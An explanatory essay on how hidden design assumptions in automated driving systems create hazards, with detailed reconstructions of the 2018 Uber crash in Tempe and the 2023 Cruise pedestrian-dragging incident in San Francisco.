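# Designers' assumptions about where hazards can appear, and how they fail in automated driving

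## How an automated car's categories carry assumptions about danger

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, including steering, braking, watching the road and choosing what to do next. Robotaxis are the best-known example. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) indicates how far the company's cars have driven. An ADS works from a simplified model of its surroundings, made up of objects, lanes, signs, speeds and likely movements. Engineers design part of that model by hand, and machine learning fills in the rest from recorded driving. The car has no deliberate response to a danger that this model cannot represent.

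An unstated assumption is a condition that a design relies on but that no requirement, category or test records. For example, a car can follow the rule that people cross the road at crosswalks without anyone having written it down. One team collects most of its pedestrian recordings at marked crossings, so the trained model is less reliable elsewhere. Another team draws the crosswalks on a map and assigns the goal "cross the road" to anyone standing near one, but has no matching goal for people halfway down the block. The testers also build their pedestrian tests around crosswalks, and the car passes. Each decision looks reasonable, but together they produce a rule that nobody proposed or reviewed. The NTSB, the US transport-crash investigator, found a similar gap in Uber's test system after a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

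### Some vocabulary

An ontology is the set of categories, properties and relations a system uses to represent its surroundings. "Truck" is a category, its height is a property, and "approaching the overpass" is a relation. Czarnecki (2026), in *Systematizing the Unusual*, defines a hazardous condition as something in a driving scenario that creates or raises the risk of a crash or other harm, and so calls for recognition and a response. The definition covers blocking an ambulance. An ontology can contain every object in a scene and still miss the hazard. One of Czarnecki's examples is a dump truck heading for an overpass with its bucket raised. Truck and overpass are both ordinary categories, but the danger depends on how the truck's height compares with the clearance under the overpass.

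Developers also write down where a system may drive. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the specific conditions for which developers design a driving system, and adds that "designed" here means "specified". These conditions typically include road types, weather and speeds. The operational domain is the set of conditions the vehicle actually meets, whether or not anyone listed them. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) lists the two as separate terms. Hawkins warns in *Defining the operating environment* that if developers leave an important condition out of the ODD, the people assuring the vehicle's safety may never consider it.

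Scenario libraries, the collections of driving situations that developers use to test a system, also contain assumptions. A scenario begins with a starting scene and continues through a series of actions and events, such as a light turning green or a tree falling across the road.

The closed-world assumption, a term from logic and databases, is that whatever is not on a list does not exist or cannot happen. People read a railway timetable this way. If it shows no train at 3 a.m., they conclude that there is no train. The rule works well for a timetable because the railway company controls the trains. A driving system can end up applying the same rule to its list of objects, or to its list of places where people cross, even though nobody controls a street in that sense.

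### From sensors to response

Driving systems have traditionally split the work into steps, each passing its output to the next, and assumptions can enter at every step.

An automated car first has to sense its surroundings. In Waymo's cars, lidar (ranging by laser) measures shape, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Engineers choose the sensors' mounting points, ranges and fields of view based on assumptions about where anything worth detecting could be. If they leave no view beneath the chassis, they are assuming that nothing there will need a response. They also make assumptions about the conditions in which sensors will work. Hawkins mentions, for example, that cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles. ISO describes the scene that a vehicle perceives as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain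 and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth".

Classification then attaches a category to each detected object. The label set is the fixed list of object classes that engineers train a perception model to output. A common kind of classifier computes a raw score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))]

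where K is the number of labels. The probabilities always add up to one. If the labels are "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist" and a loose horse comes down the road, the classifier still divides the full probability among those three. Adding a label for "other" helps only if the later steps do something sensible with it. The training data carry assumptions as well, since a model learns what a pedestrian looks like from the people, postures and places in its recordings.

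Tracking joins successive detections into one object with a history, which the system uses to calculate speed and heading. This assumes that an object remains the same thing over time. The assumption fails when a trailer comes loose from a car, because the system may have tracked the two as a single object for miles.

Path prediction estimates where each object will go next, usually using goals that engineers assign to road users or that a model learns from data. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, will probably follow the lane. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) considers a pedestrian who wants to cross near a marked crossing but outside the markings. Developers might reasonably assume that an adult would wait for the car to pass, but a child might walk straight out, believing that the crossing gives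 right of way. If the ontology puts both in one category with one set of goals, the designers have implicitly assumed that children and adults have the same goals.

The map feeds several of these steps. Waymo describes its detailed maps as a "prior" and as an additional input alongside the sensors, so the onboard computer can focus on what is moving or new, such as a sudden detour. In statistics, a prior is the probability assigned to something before looking at the evidence, and its size determines how much evidence it takes to change the conclusion. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a certain set of sensor readings is 1,000 times more likely if a person is about to cross than if not. The probability of crossing is then about 91 percent with a prior of 1 in 100, and about 9 percent with a prior of 1 in 10,000. If the prior is zero, the probability stays at zero whatever the sensors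 record. A closed-world rule about where people cross sets the prior to zero everywhere the rule leaves out.

The planner chooses the car's path, typically by comparing candidate paths and adding up penalties for delay, discomfort, broken traffic rules and possible collisions. For a single object, the collision penalty is roughly the predicted probability of contact multiplied by the penalty engineers assigned to hitting that class of object. Both numbers depend on earlier steps. Designers who assume that road debris is light may assign it a low penalty, and the planner will then choose a path with a fair chance of hitting a box over braking hard. Waymo adds an independent layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This check can stop a bad plan, but presumably only if its own inputs represent the danger.

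The final step is the response after a collision. When a driving system cannot or should not continue its trip, it is designed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Designers have to assume which stopped state is safest. Pulling over to the kerb gets the car out of traffic, but it is the safest choice only if the car has correctly identified what it hit and where that person or object is now.

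Newer systems merge many of these steps into large neural networks, but replacing the hand-written parts does not necessarily remove their assumptions. Waymo says its move to fewer, larger models lets the data determine what is relevant, in place of "brittle human priors". Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving, so Waymo's model now learns how to describe each object. However, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company still keeps explicit objects, attributes and road elements alongside the learned descriptions, partly to check the system's output while the car is driving.

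Some of Waymo's competitors rely more heavily on a single "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data directly into driving. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, calls this a source of risk, though Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so. Such a network may have no label set to inspect, but it could still pick up the crosswalk rule from the choice of recordings, where the rule would be harder to find.

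### Three kinds of failure

Assumptions about hazards fail in three main ways, and each needs a different repair.

The simplest failure is a missing category. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, so the system cannot process it properly. In the car's logs, such an object is likely to have a generic label, or one that keeps changing among several poor fits. Developers can add the category and collect examples of it, or improve how the system treats objects it cannot identify.

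A category is misplaced when designers include it but tie it to the wrong place or behaviour. For example, a system may have a "pedestrian" label but assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only near crosswalks. Its logs might then show a correct label but a wrong predicted path for someone crossing elsewhere. More pictures of pedestrians would not necessarily help, because the error is in the assumption about where pedestrians cross.

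A response is missing when the system represents the situation correctly but has no suitable action for it. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead with clear lanes around it. A planner that considers only free space would not stop, so the car would drive past the fire even if the system had recognised it. Waymo addresses this with a vision-language model, adapted from Google's Gemini, that can signal the car to turn around or take another route.

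A single crash can involve more than one of these errors. An early error often hides a later one, because if the classifier never identifies an object, nobody finds out how the planner would have handled it.

### Dangerous without a fault

All of these failures can happen when every part is working. ISO 26262, the car industry's established safety standard for electronics, covers malfunctions, on the assumption that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 covers cases where everything works as designed and the result is still dangerous. Engineers call this field safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

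*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises ISO's two kinds of design weakness as incomplete requirements and technical limitations. Either can have no effect until a specific circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, sets it off. ISO's example is an emergency-braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The camera, computer and brakes all work. The weakness is the limited accuracy of the system's perception, and the trigger is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on other circumstances, such as how closely the next car is following. For a car that drives by the crosswalk rule, the weakness is an incomplete requirement and the trigger is a person stepping off the kerb in the middle of the block.

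SOTIF sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The area numbers are those that Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

A scenario counts as "hazardous" here only if it causes hazardous behaviour in the system under study. The same pedestrian on the same street can therefore belong to Area 1 for one company's car and Area 3 for another's. The scheme also leaves out any scenario outside the ODD's written conditions.

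For Area 2, engineers assess the known problems and modify the system until the risk is acceptable. Area 3 is harder because they have to argue from tests that the risk from scenarios they have not identified is low enough. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the size of an area represents only the number of scenarios in it, while their risk also depends on how often each occurs and how severe the outcome is. For example, a hundred undiscovered scenarios in which the car scrapes a bumper may matter less than one in which it runs somebody over.

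ISO 21448 leaves much of the search for Area 3 scenarios to its users. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard offers 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are. Czarnecki adds that the standard has no systematic way of discovering hazards in the road environment. Statisticians can estimate how much a test programme has not yet covered, but their estimates depend on the categories the testers used for counting.

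### Rare events and ordinary ones that designers left out

A scenario can be unknown in the SOTIF sense because it rarely happens, or because the developers left it out even though it happens every day. Crossing away from a crosswalk is an everyday event. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road-safety agency, reports that drivers in the United States killed 7,080 pedestrians in traffic crashes in 2024, and that 73 percent of the deaths, about 14 a day, occurred away from intersections. This figure is an imperfect measure of how often people cross away from crosswalks, because some crosswalks are in the middle of a block, some intersections have no markings, and not everyone who died was crossing. Even so, the deaths are too frequent for a person on the road between intersections to count as an exotic case.

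Rare events and ordinary events that the designers left out need different remedies. More driving does turn up rare events, but slowly. If something happens on average once in 100 million miles, independently each time, a fleet still has about a 14 percent chance of covering 200 million miles without meeting it. An ordinary event that the designers left out will appear almost as soon as the cars are on the road, but somebody has to recognise it as a gap in the design instead of filing it as one pedestrian's bad behaviour. The designers could have found the gap in public crash statistics before the first test drive.

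### Why designers cannot do without assumptions

An automated car has to make some assumptions about people's behaviour to move at all. If it treated everyone on the pavement as about to leap into the road, it could not drive past a bus stop. Salem and colleagues give a more basic reason why assumptions are unavoidable. Developers can never fully define the actual operating conditions at design time, so they have to decide which ones are foreseeable. They can describe the operational design domain (ODD) in more detail, but Hawkins notes that very detailed descriptions can become too large to work with, and that nobody would claim any published ODD ontology guarantees completeness. Czarnecki suggests identifying broad categories of hazard and building systems that handle representative cases within each.

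Developers can decide which assumptions to state, test and monitor after release. If they write down an assumption such as "People in this district cross only at crosswalks" and show it to residents, any resident could quickly refute it. The written assumption also suggests testing with pedestrians in the middle of the block and tracking how often the cars encounter them. ISO 21448 calls for monitoring in the field, and Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that developers may need to reopen the risk evaluation when new triggering conditions come to light or when assumptions about traffic rules or the environment change. There is less work on what to do with an assumption once it has failed. *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (2026) describes the reuse of such failures in later designs as insufficiently explored.

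The assumptions that organisations make about each other are probably the hardest to monitor. A carmaker depends on the road authority's signs and markings, and both depend on drivers and passengers behaving roughly as expected. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), written by a consortium of manufacturers, suppliers and academics, observes that each organisation makes assumptions about the others' work, that no single body is responsible for checking them, and that nobody knows how far anyone checks them in practice. For example, a city may move a crosswalk without knowing that a car company's pedestrian model depends on its old location.

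## Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system (ADS). An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if anything went wrong. The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators could use the car's log to trace how the software classified Herzberg and what path it predicted for her. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

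Uber's ODD limited the ADS to routes the company had mapped in advance and to a top speed of 45 mph. It excluded highways, heavy rain or snow, and roads with accumulated snow, but allowed driving in the dark. None of these limits concerned where people might cross.

North Mill Avenue had signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk, but a decorative brick pattern on the median looked like a path. In a one-day count in June 2018, the city found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along roughly 500 feet of road with no sidewalk. A music event nearby probably raised the count.

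### Four classes and their goals

Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from the object's tracking history and a goal that depended on its class and location.

| Class | Goal | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in a travel lane | Follow the lane | Along the lane, adjusted for tracking history |
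| Bicyclist in a travel lane | Follow the lane | Along the lane, adjusted for tracking history |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No explicit goal | Possibly across the road, based on observed speed and direction, if the software kept classifying the person as a pedestrian |
| Other | None | Static, and an obstacle only if directly in the car's path |

The software's entry for pedestrians was based on the assumption that they cross at crosswalks. Away from a crosswalk, the software could predict a crossing path only from the person's observed movement.

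The software also stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever it changed the object's class. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software usually treated a newly reclassified object as stationary until it had a second detection under the same label. Discarding the history works badly when only the label has changed, though it makes some sense if a new label means a new object.

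### From first detection to impact

The car was heading north in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was walking from the median on its left towards the kerb on its right. This is how the NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the log:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
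| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static, because the class had changed |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static, because the class had changed |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
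| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency, and braking suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

For about four seconds, the software predicted that Herzberg would either stay still or travel up the next lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, so the car did not brake for her. It began to slow slightly, but only for a planned right turn at the next intersection.

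The effect of losing the tracking history is clearest at 4.2 and 2.6 seconds. At both points, the software had just given Herzberg a new class, and it predicted no movement, although the sensors had been detecting her for more than a second. Once the class stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would follow the lane, the usual goal for that class.

However, the lost history explains only part of the failure. The log records only changes, so the "bicycle" label assigned 2.6 seconds before impact apparently held until 1.5 seconds before. During that second or so, the software built up a history of someone moving sideways but still predicted travel along the lane. It seems to have given more weight to the goal assigned to bicycles than to the sensor measurements.

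At 1.5 seconds the class changed to "other" and the software again treated Herzberg as static. She was now partly in the car's lane, so the software planned a path around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. Jerk is the rate at which braking builds up, and passengers feel it as a jolt. In an emergency the software began what Uber called action suppression. It held back the braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began.

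After that second, the car's response depended on whether it could still avoid the collision within the braking limits. If it could, it would brake as hard as the limits allowed. If it could not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. On North Mill Avenue it was too late to avoid the collision, so the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator reached for the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

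### How much room the car had

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v² / (2a). At 44 mph, which is 19.7 metres per second, and with Uber's limit of 7 m/s², this gives

19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres.

This estimate excludes the jerk limit and any delay in the brakes. The NTSB puts the car about 350 feet (107 metres) from Herzberg when the system first detected her. The car therefore had nearly four times the distance it needed to stop.

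At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and needed about 27 metres to stop at its braking limit of 7 m/s². Based on the logged speeds, it had only about 22 metres left. Braking at the limit from that moment would still have cut its speed at the point of impact from 39 mph to roughly 17 mph. The car would also have arrived almost half a second later, when Herzberg might have been out of the way. By the time suppression ended, less than 4 metres remained.

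The jerk limit makes these figures worse. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the 1.2 seconds the car had left. The stopping distance from 44 mph rises to about 41 metres, still well under half the distance at first detection. But braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph, so ending the suppression alone would have achieved little while Uber kept that limit.

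The car could brake harder than the software allowed. Tempe police measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g at the site, or about 9 m/s². At that rate the car would stop from 43.2 mph in about 21 metres, slightly less than the 22 available, although brakes need some time to reach full force.

### What the jaywalking explanation leaves out

Many people know this crash as the one in which the car could not recognise jaywalkers. That account dates from early November 2019, when the NTSB released more than 400 pages of documents two weeks before it adopted its final report. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* made the stronger claim that the system could classify people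 as pedestrians only if they were near a crosswalk.

The NTSB's wording probably encouraged this reading. Its *Vehicle Automation Report*, released that week, says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian "because" she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The final report contains nearly the same sentence. But both documents also explain that the software could predict a path for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, provided it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. This implies that it could apply the label there. In its final analysis, the NTSB states that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. The crosswalk rule therefore appears to have affected the goals the system assigned to pedestrians, not its ability to label them as pedestrians.

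This does not explain why the software never labelled Herzberg correctly. The NTSB says only that identifying objects is difficult for any ADS. Herzberg was walking with a bicycle, which may have contributed by combining features of two classes.

Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarises the first official findings, in which Uber stated that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving. According to the later, more specific account, the car could brake at up to 7 m/s² in an emergency, but only after the one-second delay and only if that would prevent the collision.

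The NTSB attributes the wrong path prediction to a combination of three faults: the software did not identify Herzberg as a pedestrian, discarded her movement history when it reclassified her, and had no jaywalking goal to assign. A steady "pedestrian" label alone might have been enough, since the software could then have predicted a path from her movement. The other two fixes seem weaker on their own. A jaywalking goal would not have helped someone whom the software kept labelling as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Keeping the history would have preserved several seconds of sideways movement, but the lane-following goal might still have outweighed it.

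Each of Uber's rules was more tolerable if another part of the system worked. If labels rarely changed, the missing goal mattered less, because the software could fall back on observed movement, and discarding history did little harm. Suppressing braking was acceptable only if the operator was watching the road. A test with a clearly visible pedestrian in the middle of the block could have gone well without revealing the problem, because the label would not have changed.

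### What Uber already knew

Uber's test fleet had driven this route, an 11.2-mile loop, about 50,000 times before the crash. If every run was a full circuit, that comes to about 560,000 miles.

Uber prepared its operators for people crossing outside crosswalks, although its software had no goal for such a crossing. Operators trained on a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. The operator in the crash and several colleagues told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing. Operators could use a tablet in the car to report unusual behaviour by the ADS, but they first had to notice a wrong prediction, and there is little sign of one when a car happens to pass a pedestrian safely.

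Crash records would not have helped. The ten-year history of that stretch of road listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries. Uber's own records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, but most were other drivers running into the test cars, and in none did an Uber car hit a pedestrian. The fleet's recordings would have been a better source. Without waiting for a crash, Uber could have checked how often the software changed its classification of a single object, and compared the paths it predicted with where people actually went a few seconds later.

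The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

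The investigators also found that Uber contributed to the crash through its inadequate safety risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a system closely when it rarely fails. Other contributing factors they cited were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

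The finding about the operator is compatible with a design failure. Uber's design relied on an alert person to make up for the software's limits, and the company had reason to doubt that its operators were always alert. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It seldom reviewed footage from the cameras facing the operators, and there is no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's. In autumn 2017 Uber also cut the crew from two people to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do. At the time, the group had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan, so nobody had the job of comparing what the software assumed with what the operators were seeing.

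### The braking system that Uber switched off

The XC90's factory-installed automatic emergency braking, sold as City Safety, could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

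After the crash, Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, changing her walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. According to the NTSB, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. In the 17 runs without a collision, the car did not need to stop completely because slowing down gave her time to walk past.

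The simulation assumed ideal sensors and had Herzberg walking in a straight line at constant speed. In every variation the car recognised her as a person on a collision course as soon as she was within 50 metres and in the camera's view. Uber's system had failed at this recognition step, so the simulation shows what City Safety could do after a correct detection, but provides little evidence of how reliably it would have detected a person with a bicycle at night.

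The results also look somewhat generous given the system's stated limits. City Safety could respond to pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph and slow the car by at most 28 mph, so from its actual speed the car would still have been going about 15 mph.

Physical tests give Volvo's result some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. Despite the figure of 17 in 20, the NTSB concluded only that City Safety might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber switched the system off without matching its abilities, which removed a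 layer of protection that did not depend on the classes and goals used by Uber's own software.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018, with extensive changes to the software. The software could now assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It also kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, so it no longer lost the evidence of movement.

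Uber removed action suppression in stages and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. It also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, which cut the time needed to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to 0.35. City Safety now stayed on while the ADS was driving. Within nine months, Uber had resolved the technical conflict that had justified switching City Safety off, by moving its radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command would take priority.

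The company put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also set up a safety department independent of the development and testing teams and began building a formal safety management system.

Uber then replayed the crash in simulation with a September 2018 version of its software. Uber told investigators that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber ran this test itself, on a case its engineers already knew. The new software also differed in many ways, so the test does not show which change was responsible for the different result.

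Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. At 25 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres, a third of the distance it needs at 44 mph.

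## San Francisco, 2023: a pedestrian under the car

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked into its lane. The robotaxi stopped, then set off again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running a paid taxi service in the city. Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, which failed before the impact, Cruise's car caused part of the harm afterwards, in a period for which its designers had made separate assumptions.

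The technical record comes from Cruise (2024), a filing with California's utilities regulator that contains two reports the company commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash itself. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges their timelines. Koopman, a vehicle-safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light, and the public version of Exponent's analysis has many redactions. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, which places it in the field of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

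### From the green light to the final stop

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi nearer the kerb. When the light turned green, both drove into the intersection. On the far side, the woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed in front of the robotaxi, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are measured from the robotaxi's first contact with her.

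| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.8 | about 15 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | about 17.6 | The software stops tracking her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
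| −0.41 | | The software predicts a collision with "occupied space" |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | | The car begins to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | | Traction control activates |
| 5.8 | | The software enters a degraded state and begins to stop the car |
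| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

### Other road users who hit each other

The robotaxi's software had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute and had correctly labelled her as a pedestrian. It was also tracking the Nissan, and by 4.8 seconds before impact it had predicted paths on which she and the Nissan could collide. But according to Exponent, the software only checked whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own, not whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might hit each other.

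The system had therefore classified both objects correctly, but it had no way to represent that they were about to collide with each other. The public text of Exponent's report does not explain this omission. The amount of computation may have been one reason. With 40 road users in view, a planner makes 40 comparisons with its own path, and comparing every pair of road users adds 780. But most pairs are too far apart to matter, and here the software had already calculated both paths. False alarms might be a better explanation, since predicted paths in a busy city constantly cross without anybody getting hurt.

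A second paper, Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), proposes a simpler response. Even if designers decide that they cannot predict where a struck pedestrian will land, the car can slow down near a likely collision to give itself more time. The logged speeds suggest that the robotaxi could have stopped before reaching the pedestrian if it had only held the 15 mph it was doing when she stopped in the next lane. It would have been about 10 metres from the point of impact when she landed, instead of 6.5. After the same half-second delay before braking, it would still have had about 6.6 metres left, roughly the distance Exponent calculated it would need to stop from 18.4 mph.

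The robotaxi accelerated almost continuously. It more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was walking across its lane, because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be clear by the time it arrived. Koopman objects that a confident prediction is a poor reason to give up reaction time, and that California's traffic code requires drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

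### A person who dropped out of tracking

After the Nissan hit the woman, she tumbled over its hood and roof, and the robotaxi's software could no longer track her steadily, which Koopman describes as the car in effect forgetting her. The software dropped her track 2.0 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. It recognised her intermittently until 0.3 seconds before impact, but never for long enough to predict her path.

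This rule applies the closed-world assumption to time by treating a person the tracker cannot follow now as absent. Uber's software had also discarded a pedestrian's history, but because her label changed. The rule does little harm when someone walks behind a parked van and comes out again, but it is a bad rule when a car has just struck someone a few feet away, since she is almost certainly still nearby and possibly on the ground. Koopman recommends that designers find a way to account for vulnerable people whom the tracker has lost.

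The car's collision checker looked for anything occupying the car's path, so it did not have to identify the pedestrian. Cruise had also programmed the car to treat an unclassified object as a possible pedestrian, whereas Uber's software had treated unknown objects as static. The checker predicted a collision 0.41 seconds before impact, and its warning led to the only evasive action the car took. Koopman counts this among the things that went right.

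Exponent calculated that a braking command at 0.78 seconds, when the pedestrian landed in the lane, would just have avoided contact. The software sent its command about half a second later, and the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit her. Any earlier braking in that half-second would have made the impact less severe.

Cruise announced that its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. Exponent wrote more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted when a Nissan hit her first. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, which left the software more than two seconds to start braking. Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, because people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who saw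 the first collision and responded in two seconds would have braked about 0.9 seconds before the second, which is barely in time.

### How a frontal impact became a side impact

Cruise had planned for collisions with pedestrians. A separate collision detection system registered contact, estimated how severe it was and chose a response. The estimate depended partly on what the car had hit and where. The system had only two classes of object, vulnerable road users and large objects such as motor vehicles, and it treated anything unidentified as a vulnerable road user. This cautious choice meant that losing the "pedestrian" label did not affect what the car did next.

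The system misjudged where the car had hit the woman. To determine which side of the car had made contact, it used her tracked position just before impact. By then she was lying face down, so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed in place. For a side impact, Cruise had chosen a milder response called an outermost lane stop, in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road. The designers had assumed that the system would know where a person was at the moment of impact, when the car's body is most likely to hide that person from its sensors. They had also assumed that a car can safely drive away after hitting somebody with its side. That looks doubtful even when the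 system correctly identifies a side impact, because a person who falls beside a car can end up in front of its rear wheels.

### Pulling over as the safe choice

Cruise designed the pullover to reach a minimal risk condition. Under the definition used by California's Department of Motor Vehicles, a vehicle enters this state when its driving system fails or a human does not take over on request. Koopman points out that the engineering standard behind the term, SAE J3016, requires only that the stop reduce the risk of a crash. Both definitions suit a car that has broken down in traffic, where the main danger is that someone will run into it, but neither mentions a person who is already hurt and lying under the car.

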